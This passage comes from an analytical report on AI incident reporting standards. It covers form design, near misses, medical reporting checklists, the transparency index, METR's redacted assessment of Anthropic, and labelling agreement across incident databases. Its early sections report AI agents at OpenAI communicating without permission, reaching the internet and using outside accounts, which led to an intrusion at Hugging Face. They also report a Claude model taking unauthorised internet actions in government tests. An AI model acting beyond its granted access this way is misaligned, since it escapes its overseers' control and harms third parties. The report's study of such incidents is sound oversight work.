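These accounts fill far more fields than California's form would have required. Anthropic's description of the safeguards is especially useful because the company reported that the filters and monitoring were off but the models still had their safety training. The severity entries are the weakest because readers can't compare one company's "unprecedented" with another's "serious", although they can rate severity themselves from the facts about harm.

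OpenAI's timeline shows why a single field for the date of detection may not be enough. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after an outage, but the leaders who handled it didn't know how significant the earlier activity was. The alert that led to the full investigation came on 19 July. OpenAI could have entered any of these dates in good faith. If a 15-day deadline had started in late May, it would have passed weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. A form should probably have separate fields for the date anyone in the organisation first noticed the problem and the date the organisation recognised it as an incident.

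The updates also changed the substance of the report. OpenAI's first account mentioned an unreleased model "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later, the company explained that this was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Anyone who recorded the event on 21 July and never checked for updates would have missed those services. Anthropic dated its one correction, which was to the name of a test. This is good practice, but readers of a web page have to notice such changes themselves, whereas a numbered follow-up report could alert everyone who held the first one.

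Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the detail in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts at the end of July. Neither company could have completed the incident record alone, because Hugging Face had the evidence from its own servers, while only OpenAI knew which models were involved and what it had told them to do. An incident form therefore needs a way to link reports from different organisations about the same event.

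The outside review did not cover why the warning in May went no further, which is an important part of the cause. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or investigation had worked. The reviewers could check the explanation of the agents' behaviour, but readers have only OpenAI's account of why the warning was not taken further.

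According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises another outlet's reporting, the EU's AI Office also found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, and then sent its requests.

In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a further case from its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet, to which the institute had deliberately given it access. Because a government body ran the tests, a law that requires only developers to report incidents would depend on the institute to tell Anthropic what had happened.

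### Near misses and the burden of long forms

Dixon and Frase want mandatory reports of all incidents, however minor, and of near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a working definition of incidents that also includes events that could have caused harm but didn't, in line with safety research in other fields. It notes that experts had not agreed on a definition by July 2025. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses to find dangerous conditions before anyone is hurt, and that AI has no widely used equivalent. Minor incidents can also add up to serious harm, as the sexual deepfakes made with Grok did.

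OpenAI's experience partly supports this view. If the company had been required to report the unintended internet access in May, someone would have had to describe it, and the people who responded to the outage in July might have understood what they were dealing with. But OpenAI's staff had already seen the warning, and a report to the state wouldn't necessarily have reached the right people inside the company.

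The main objection is the amount of work, both for the people who report and for the authorities who read the reports. If the hospital's pharmacists caught 30 wrong doses a month and had to fill in a 29-field form for each, they might stop reporting them, or stop looking. An authority that received thousands of these forms could easily overlook the one about a fatal dose. It is also hard to say what counts as a near miss. A pharmacist who stops a wrong dose at the bedside has clearly prevented harm, but a wrong answer that a patient immediately recognised as absurd may not have put anyone in danger.

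These are good arguments against long reports of every near miss, but they don't justify ignoring them. The hospital could send a monthly count of wrong doses by medicine and chatbot version, and a full report only for those that could have killed someone. The OECD's category of "serious hazard" would be a natural threshold for full reports. The monthly counts would show whether one version made mistakes more often than the last, if the hospital also gave the number of conversations.

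Companies may delete or overwrite logs and settings, so defenders of long forms are right that investigators can't recover some details unless someone records them at the time. But a company can keep these records without typing them into a form. A short initial report could require it to do so while the authority decides whether it needs a longer report. Sidhu and colleagues' staged template would allow this, and the Commission already treats reporting as a process with several steps.

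The burden also depends on who is reporting. Dixon and Frase's earlier proposal combined mandatory reports from organisations with voluntary reports and reports from citizens, but Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how to help people without technical knowledge. The patient's daughter can't be expected to know the chatbot's version, which its developer can easily look up. A button in the chatbot for reporting harmful answers could attach the version, the date and, with her consent, the conversation, so she would only have to describe what happened to her father.

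## Whether reporting standards change what gets reported

To learn whether a reporting standard makes a difference, researchers have to compare what people report under it with what they would have reported anyway, because people can ignore a standard and reports can improve without one. The most reliable way is to apply the standard to randomly chosen authors and not to others. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI developers, so the best evidence comes from medicine, where journals have used reporting checklists since the 1990s.

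### When journals endorse a checklist

CONSORT is a checklist for reports of randomised trials. It covers details such as how the researchers chose the number of patients to enrol and how they assigned patients to treatments. In *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (2012), Turner, Shamseer and colleagues summarise their review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials.

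Journals that endorsed CONSORT reported trials more completely than other journals on 25 of 27 measures, and 5 of these differences were statistically significant. One of the 5 was in explaining how staff kept the person enrolling patients from knowing which treatment the next patient would get, which prevents favouritism. The share of trials that explained this properly was 81% higher in endorsing journals (99% interval 25% to 161%), so if 30% of trials elsewhere explained it, about 54% would in endorsing journals. Descriptions of the treatments were equally complete in both groups.

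None of the 50 evaluations assigned journals at random, so endorsement may not be the cause of fuller reporting. Journals that endorse a checklist may also have stricter editors or attract more careful authors. Reporting has also improved over time. *Completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials*, a study of 177 stroke trials, found that the average score on a shortened CONSORT scale rose from 4.9 in 1997–2000 to 6.8 in 2010–2016. Comparing a journal before and after endorsement would therefore attribute part of that general rise to the endorsement. In the stroke study, endorsement was still associated with fuller reports after adjustment for the period and the journal's prominence, but the adjustment could not account for unmeasured differences.

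"Endorsement" also covered very different policies. A journal counted as an endorser if it praised CONSORT in an editorial, recommended it in its instructions to authors, or required a completed checklist with each paper. Turner and colleagues could not determine which journals checked compliance. They concluded that endorsement had been a weak intervention so far and that reporting remained inadequate even where journals endorsed the checklist. Three of the five researchers led the CONSORT group, which gave them an interest in the result.

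### When a journal requires a checklist but nobody checks it

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised experiment with ARRIVE, a checklist for reports of animal research. The CONSORT evidence lacks an experiment of this kind. Between March and June 2015, PLOS ONE randomly divided 1,689 submitted papers into two groups. It told the authors in one group to complete the checklist and give the page on which each item appeared, and it handled the other papers as usual. The authors, editors and peer reviewers didn't know a study was under way.

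The journal accepted 672 of the papers. Two trained assessors scored each paper without knowing its group, and a third resolved their disagreements. No paper in either group met all 38 parts of the checklist.

| What the paper reported | Usual handling | Checklist required |
|---|---|---|
| Living conditions of the animals, such as light, temperature and food | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
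| How they chose the number of animals | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Whether the people who judged the results knew which animals had which treatment | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| Median share of the checklist's parts that a paper met | 36.8% | 39.5% |

Only the improvement in reporting living conditions was statistically significant. The 12-point difference for random assignment would rarely arise by chance in a single comparison, but it was one of dozens, and Hair and colleagues had not planned to examine it separately. They designed the trial to detect large changes, such as a rise from 30% to 50%, so the trial doesn't rule out small benefits. But the checklist achieved little on the items that help readers judge bias, such as blinded assessment, which matter more than details such as cage lighting.

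The checklist was nominally mandatory, but if a paper lacked one, the journal sent it back once and then let it proceed without one. No one ever compared a completed checklist with the text of the paper, so an author could enter a page number for every item whether or not the information was there.

Some evidence suggests that checking compliance helps. Hair and colleagues cite studies of ten Nature journals that made authors complete a different checklist when they first revised a paper. Reporting improved significantly compared with similar journals. They also cite earlier work in which reporting improved when reviewers checked papers against a guideline during peer review. The Nature comparison wasn't randomised, so the evidence that enforcement works is weaker than the evidence that unchecked requests don't work.

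The wording of a checklist also matters, because editors can't enforce an item consistently if trained assessors can't agree on what satisfies it. The ARRIVE assessors agreed almost perfectly on whether a paper's title named the species, but they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict on whether the paper stated its unit of analysis, such as individual animals or cages.

### Medical trials of AI

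CONSORT-AI, which extends the CONSORT checklist to trials of AI systems, appeared in September 2020. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* examined 65 later trials, which met a median of 90% of the items. The checklist's contribution is unclear, because only 10 of the trial reports mentioned using it and only 3 of the 52 journals endorsed or required it. Some authors may have followed CONSORT-AI without mentioning it, and others probably reported most of the items out of habit. Readers can't distinguish these explanations using a study that measures adherence only after a standard appears.

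The high median also hides gaps in AI-specific details. Many of the trials did not state the algorithm's version, so a hospital can't tell whether the product on sale is the one the researchers tested. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* describes a similar pattern in newer trials. Nearly all (98.6%) stated the AI's intended use in the title or abstract, but only 36.5% fully reported an analysis of its errors, and none fully explained how the researchers had handled poor-quality input data. Authors seem to report what they would have written anyway and omit what requires extra work.

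### Early evidence from machine learning

Model cards followed the same pattern when they were voluntary. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang et al., 2024) found that developers on Hugging Face filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads of those models then rose moderately. If the cards caused the rise, developers have a commercial reason to write them, though not necessarily to include unflattering results.

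NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. Pineau and colleagues reported in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2021) that about 75% of that year's accepted papers came with code, compared with less than half the year before. But the conference had also introduced a policy that encouraged authors to share code, so the figures don't show how much of the increase was due to the checklist.

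### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A group of academics has published three editions of an index that scores companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. A company earns one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. The indicators include training data, computing power, evaluations and usage.

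| Edition | Average score | Companies | Indicators | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 10 | Original set | Researchers collected what was already public |
| 2024 | 58 | 14 | Original set | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 41 | 13 | New set | 7 companies submitted reports; researchers collected information on the other 6 |

The rise in 2024 is some of the best evidence that outsiders can change what AI companies publish. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in their 2024 reports, and every company in both editions released some. There was no comparison group, but the companies disclosed this information in reports written for the index, and they probably would not have done so if nobody had asked. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency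 Index* (2024) more cautiously credits the index together with other pressures.

Unlike the ARRIVE requirement, the index had researchers who read every submission, discussed it with the company and decided whether each answer was good enough. They also published a ranking, so a company that gave a vague answer lost a point in public.

The fall to 41 in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers changed three things at once, including the set of companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new, and all four scored below the average. The published group averages imply that the nine returning companies averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the fall. Five companies from 2024 also dropped out, so even the averages of 58 and 49 cover different sets of companies.

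The indicators changed as well, and some became more demanding. The 2025 set covers, for example, whether a company discloses the five largest sources of each kind of training data and whether it has measured how far its training data overlaps with its tests. A company could therefore have published the same information in both years and lost points. Scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators would show how large this effect was.

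Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to search for their information. This may help explain why Mistral lost 37 points, the largest fall, although Anthropic lost only 5. It can't explain the falls at Meta (29 points) and OpenAI (14), which did submit reports.

Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, though it remained one of the highest scorers. Wan and colleagues found other similar cases. The index therefore supports the claim that some companies became less open, but not that the industry's openness fell by 17 points.

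Most companies in the 2025 edition published many evaluation results, though often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests, and such overlap can inflate a model's score.

### Have the newer formats had an effect?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of developers' reports from before and after the introduction of STREAM, Every Eval Ever or Evaluation Cards. The three companies' reports that were graded against STREAM predate the checklist, so the grades provide only a baseline. The Evaluation Cards audit measures what is in a database, so its figures could improve when volunteers add missing details, even if developers publish nothing new.

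A useful study would grade the same companies' later reports with the same criteria. Because reporting might have improved without STREAM, the graders could also grade the companies' reporting of cybersecurity tests, which STREAM doesn't cover. If reporting improved only for chemical and biological tests, STREAM would be a plausible cause. A platform could also run a trial like the one at PLOS ONE, asking half of its contributors, chosen at random, to answer every question about their settings, and then checking the answers against their logs.

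### Why developers leave things out

Reporting forms take time to complete. At PLOS ONE, requiring the ARRIVE checklist raised the median time a paper spent in the editorial office from six days to nine. That was for one checklist on one paper, whereas a model report may cover dozens of tests. Developers also often write documentation after they have finished the work, and *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues) points out that information can be lost in the meantime. An engineer who tried five prompts in March may not remember in June why the team chose one of them, and a release deadline leaves little time to find out.

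Some companies have stronger commercial incentives to disclose than others. In the 2025 index, companies that sell mainly to businesses disclosed much more than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

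Training data was one of the topics on which companies disclosed least, probably in part because of legal risk. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case in 2025, and a published list of a model's largest data sources could help others bring similar claims. A frank account of an incident could also be used as evidence against the company that wrote it. Developers also have good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker.

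A company may withhold a detail because it fears attackers, competitors or both. Outsiders usually can't tell which motive was decisive, because the company has reason to call the detail dangerous in either case.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models' scores, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

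Readers can see this conclusion but not most of the grounds for it. As METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep confidential anything that might help its competitors develop AI faster. The missing material included an analysis of what might slow further progress, and Mowshowitz regretted its removal.

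A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, repeated that the information could speed up other developers and added that it was commercially very sensitive. White declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. The assessment concerned the danger of AI progressing too fast, and publishing methods that speed up progress would add to that danger. But the redactions also protect the company's lead. They matter more than usual here because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate.

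METR had also negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. If METR hadn't had that right, readers might have assumed that its findings rested only on the public evidence.

Access also let METR check Anthropic's earlier public statements. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out the uncertainty, which readers most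 needed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Remedies for different omissions

A platform or conference can refuse a submission that lacks the number of questions or the model version. This takes little effort when software does the checking, and it works on people who leave things out in haste. But software can't judge whether an explanation is adequate, so someone has to read the answers, as researchers did for the transparency index. A large developer can also avoid the platform and publish its scores in its own announcement.

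An evaluation harness can automatically save the prompt, settings and software versions while the test runs, so nobody has to reconstruct them from memory. It can't record why the developer chose the test or whether the developer set the threshold before seeing the score. The developer also still decides whether to release the log, so logging doesn't prevent deliberate omissions.

The law can compel reporting from companies that would not volunteer it, and Chmielinski and colleagues argue that documentation should be mandatory. There is little evidence yet on the effects of legal requirements. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher in the 2025 index, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. But they had chosen to sign, and the researchers finished scoring within about three months of the code's publication. The law's greatest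 value may be the power to demand documents, which the British committee did not use when it wrote to Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the full METR report.

Under confidential disclosure, which STREAM already accepts for sensitive details, an outside body reads the full evidence and tells the public whether the report gives a fair account of it. METR has done this several times, with different results:

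- In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It found the evidence generally clearly represented, and it discussed the redactions in the public version.
- METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it says so.
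- In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and imprecise questions.

The May review shows that an outside body can publicly disagree with the company that gave it access. But the company has to consent, and a company that expects criticism can refuse access or narrow the questions, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion. A regulator could reduce this weakness by choosing the reviewer and guaranteeing access. The reviewer could also state, for each important fact the company withheld, whether it saw the fact and whether the conclusion depends on it.

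## Whether standardised reports make AI harms comparable

Two hospitals could fully complete the same incident form and still produce records that nobody can compare, for instance because they rate the same injury differently. Comparing AI harms between countries or years requires people to label the same case in the same way, and databases to hold the same cases or at least select them in the same way. The counts must also measure the same thing, such as injured patients per million conversations rather than news stories about injuries.

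### Why 88% agreement can be poor

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 incident reports and decide whether the harm in each was serious.

| | Second reviewer: serious | Second reviewer: not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: serious | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| First reviewer: not serious | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 88 reports, but most of that agreement would have happened anyway. If each had picked ten reports at random, both would have picked the same report 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would have passed over it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance alone therefore gives 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the remaining 18 points the reviewers achieved:

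κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa here is low. Of the 16 cases that at least one reviewer called serious, the two reviewers agreed on only 4. A regulator who investigated only the first reviewer's ten serious cases would miss six that the second reviewer called serious.

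Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If both reviewers had called half the reports serious and still agreed on 88%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. Researchers therefore can't rank two taxonomies by comparing kappas from different samples. Small samples also make kappa imprecise. With 100 reports, the 95% interval around the 0.33 runs from about 0 to 0.7.

When reviewers can give a case several labels, researchers use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels both reviewers chose by the number that either chose. If one reviewer labels the overdose "physical harm" and "wrong advice", and another labels it "physical harm" and "system error", they share one label out of three and score 0.33. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, which the Jaccard index does not, and works with any number of reviewers. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports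 firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Gwet's AC1 also corrects for chance, and it falls less than kappa when one category dominates.

### How far people agree about AI incidents

Several research groups have measured agreement on how to label AI incidents, mostly to check their own labels. Bieringer and colleagues developed a security taxonomy, and three members of their team each tagged the same five incidents. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied what companies, courts and others did after incidents. Two annotators separately chose up to five of 32 kinds of response for each of 300 records. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children and measured agreement between coders on a random 150. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues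 (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, had a language model sort 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms, and two researchers judged its labels on 60 of them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, asked three or four people to decide whether incidents matched a precisely worded question.

| Study | Cases | What people decided | Agreement |
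|---|---|---|---|
| Bieringer and colleagues | 5 security incidents | Tags for the fields of the taxonomy | Mean Jaccard 0.71 |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | 300 records | Which responses followed | Pooled Jaccard 0.66; pooled kappa 0.76 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 incidents involving children | Category of harm | Alpha 0.73 |
| | | How the system failed | Alpha 0.67 |
| | | Whether to flag a plausible worst case | Kappa 0.58 |
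| Rowe and colleagues | 60 Reddit posts | Whether all, some or none of the model's labels were right | 71.7%; AC1 0.645 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Self-driving car incidents | Whether the incident fitted the question | Mean kappa 0.56 |
| | Chatbot incidents | Whether the incident fitted the question | Mean kappa 0.68 |

These figures are moderate. Careful people agree about most cases, but not often enough for a researcher to trust small differences between categories or years. Jiao and colleagues therefore say that all their findings about how systems failed are provisional.

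Average agreement scores also obscure low agreement on whole records and on particular labels. In the study of responses, the two annotators chose identical sets of labels for only 81 of the 300 records (27%), and their kappa for one rare label, protections against conflicts of interest, was 0.17.

Two of the studies probably overstate how well people would agree if they started from scratch. Popchanovska and colleagues gave their annotators a list of actions that a language model had extracted from each news article, so the annotators couldn't disagree about what the article said. The researchers who checked the Reddit labels judged a model's suggestions instead of choosing labels themselves. They accepted 89.2% of the labels after discussing their disagreements, but both the shared starting point and the discussion can reduce disagreement.

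Harm is one of the hardest things to classify. In the security pilot, coders disagreed most on the fields about harm, and two of the three had much less background in the subject than the third. Bieringer and colleagues conclude that coders need written guidance. They had already revised the questions and definitions after an earlier round with 16 incidents, so the 0.71 comes from an improved version. The pilot covered only five incidents and its coders came from the team itself, so the result shows that the taxonomy is usable, but not how well a hospital or a regulator could apply it.

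Written rules settle many disputes over how to classify a harm, but only among people who follow the same rules. In one case, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a loss of autonomy, because nobody was physically injured and the student lost their liberty. Another careful team could easily have a rule that classes it as psychological harm. Coders within each team might then agree very closely with one another, while the two teams' statistics differed.

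*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by Lambros and Wilson (2026), provides some rare evidence about agreement between groups. OWASP, the software security non-profit, publishes a ranked list of the main security risks in language model software. Lambros and Wilson used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents into that list's categories. When they applied the same method to 46 incidents curated by another OWASP project, it reproduced only 26% of that project's labels. This is far below any figure in the table, though agreement might be higher for other incidents, since all 46 concerned AI agents.

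### Labelling everything with one model

A single language model could label every database, which would avoid differences in how human teams apply the rules. In the security pilot, ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55, and Bieringer and colleagues advised against using it without people. Results have improved quickly since then. In the study of responses, GPT-5-mini had a pooled Jaccard index of 0.76 with one annotator and 0.81 with the other, compared with 0.66 between the two annotators. Mengesha and colleagues found a similar pattern with Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose mean kappa with people was 0.69 for self-driving cars and 0.81 for chatbots, higher than the people's agreement with each other. Part of the difference between ChatGPT and GPT-5-mini may come from the task, because GPT-5-mini chose from a fixed list while the security taxonomy has open-ended tags.

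The last result is uncertain because Mengesha and colleagues ran one model once and had only a few pairs of raters to compare. One person's decisions on the chatbot cases also matched the model's perfectly, and the researchers suspect this was because that person had seen the model's labels.

Labels can be consistent and still be wrong. Lambros and Wilson checked their models' labels by hand and found that 93% of the incidents labelled as prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions that hijack a model) belonged in that category, but only 13% of those labelled as weaknesses in the databases that models search did. Comparing the raw counts for the two categories would therefore be misleading. As with graders in evaluations, the solution is to measure the error rates and correct for them. Lambros and Wilson did this, but they had no hand-checked labels for measuring accuracy on incidents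 outside software security.

Even after the correction, the ranking based on incidents agreed only weakly with a ranking by about 29 security practitioners. Kappa was about 0.20, and its 90% interval included zero. The practitioners could still be right, because they rated how important each risk was, whereas the corpus shows how often each kind of problem reached a public record, and a rare flaw can be the most dangerous one. OWASP combined the two measures in its 2026 list and gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight.

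### Whether the databases hold the same cases

The three best-known public databases all rely heavily on news stories, but they collect and count them differently.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How cases arrive | Contributors submit reports, mostly news articles | Anyone can submit a case | A news platform supplies groups of articles about the same event |
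| Who selects them | Human editors | Human reviewers | Language models |
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm | Incidents and controversies that involve AI, algorithms or automation | Incidents and, separately, hazards |
| What one entry represents | An event, or sometimes a group of related events | An incident or a controversy | Articles about an event, grouped within four days |
| Size in 2026 | More than 1,500 | About 1,480 | More than 16,600 |

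The OECD monitor has about eleven times as many entries as the others, but not necessarily eleven times as many harms. More than a third of its entries are hazards rather than actual harms. Its software processes news in four-day windows, so an article about a lawsuit can become a second entry for a death recorded months earlier. It also includes general stories about trends. The AI Incident Database files later articles under the original incident, and *From Incidents to Insights* found between 1 and 58 reports per incident.

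The contents of the two smaller databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, depend on who contributes. When Agarwal and Nene examined both in May 2024 for *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. An apparent trend in AI could therefore come from one contributor reading different sources. Nearly half of AIAAIC's cases concerned the United States. AIAAIC also listed events that other databases might reject, such as Adobe's use of images from a competitor's AI to train its own.

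Most harms probably never reach any of these collections. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and tell others. The database then has to find the report, and the report has to fit its definition of an incident. If half of all cases passed each step, fewer than 2% would be recorded. Some harms are also more likely to be recorded than others. A chatbot's shocking answer to an articulate American is likely to be included, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English is not.

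None of these studies measured how many cases the databases share. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on many of the same sources. Popchanovska and colleagues combined 9,705 entries from all three databases but didn't remove cases that appeared in more than one. Jiao and colleagues did remove duplicates, which left 1,143 cases from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database, but those totals aren't enough to work out how many cases the databases had in common.

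The overlap would be worth measuring because epidemiologists can use it to estimate how many cases are missing from every source. Suppose one database has 100 overdoses involving chatbots, another has 80, and 40 appear in both. The first database contains half of the second one's cases. If it also contains half of all cases, there were 200 in total, of which 60 appear in neither database. This method, called capture-recapture, assumes that the two databases find cases independently. If they draw on the same newspapers, the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

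One indirect comparison suggests that the databases hold quite different material. Popchanovska and colleagues used the same model to check one article per entry for any response to the incident. It found none for 5% of entries in the AI Incident Database, 18% in AIAAIC and 35% in the OECD monitor. Some of the 35% may be articles that don't describe an incident, because they told the model to give the same answer for those. Even so, an estimate of how often AI incidents go unanswered would be seven times as high using the OECD monitor as using the AI Incident Database.

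### What a count of incidents measures

Figures from the same database can differ widely if studies define terms differently. *From Incidents to Insights* reports that only 5.8% of new incidents in the AI Incident Database had a response, whereas Popchanovska and colleagues found one for 95% of its entries. The first figure includes only official statements in which the developer or deployer acknowledged the incident. The second includes any action taken in response, by anyone, such as a lawsuit or a police investigation.

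Changes over time are harder to interpret because a count of reported incidents combines three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that someone reports

The amount of use is the exposure. In this invented example, a hospital chatbot becomes safer while its reported incidents triple.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 million | 3 million |
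| Harms per million conversations | 200 | 100 |
| Actual harms | 200 | 300 |
| Share reported | 5% | 10% |
| Reported incidents | 10 | 30 |

The number of harms did rise, so the hospital has reason to worry. But a manager who saw only the last row might withdraw a chatbot that had halved its error rate. The hospital can't tell the three causes apart using the incident records alone.

### A method for separating harm from use

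Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to do this with public data. The analyst begins with a question in the SORT format, "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event to count and T the timeframe. For the hospital, the question might be "Among patients who ask the chatbot about a medicine, how many take a wrong dose on its advice per year?" Writing the question this way makes the analyst decide in advance whether to count patients, conversations or news reports.

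The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure in two periods. The best evidence is a direct count from an authoritative source, then a combination of partial sources, then experts' estimates. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, or they can't agree, the analyst gives no estimate. The trends in harm and exposure together determine a label.

| Label | Harm per use | Amount of use |
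|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat |
| Unclassifiable | At least one of the two trends is too uncertain | |

Their main example is people in the US seeking support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event occurs when the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. The table shows how much the answer depends on what the analyst counts.

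| What the analyst counts | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms those entries stand for | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
| Individual people's cases among those entries | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times |
| Individual people's cases among those entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
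| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations in which people sought support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Share of those conversations with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Nearly halved |

The range in the second row is enormous because the twelve entries cover very different things. Six each describe one person's suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three describe safety tests, and three describe a wider pattern. One of those last three covers OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and another covers chatbot characters on several platforms that seemed designed to promote harm. A language model estimated how many harms each entry represented, and these two entries account for almost the whole total. Counting each entry as one incident would give OpenAI's statement about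 its entire user base the same weight as one person's death.

The OECD monitor had more than six times as many matching entries for 2025, but only half as many individual cases once Mengesha and colleagues had removed duplicates and general stories. (They seem to have counted slightly different things, since the six cases from the AI Incident Database include suicidal thoughts.)

Mengesha and colleagues calculated the estimates in millions from user numbers and test results, not from incident records. They adjusted ChatGPT's user numbers to cover all chatbots but only American users. They then multiplied the result by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often its models responded badly: 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8%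 from October.

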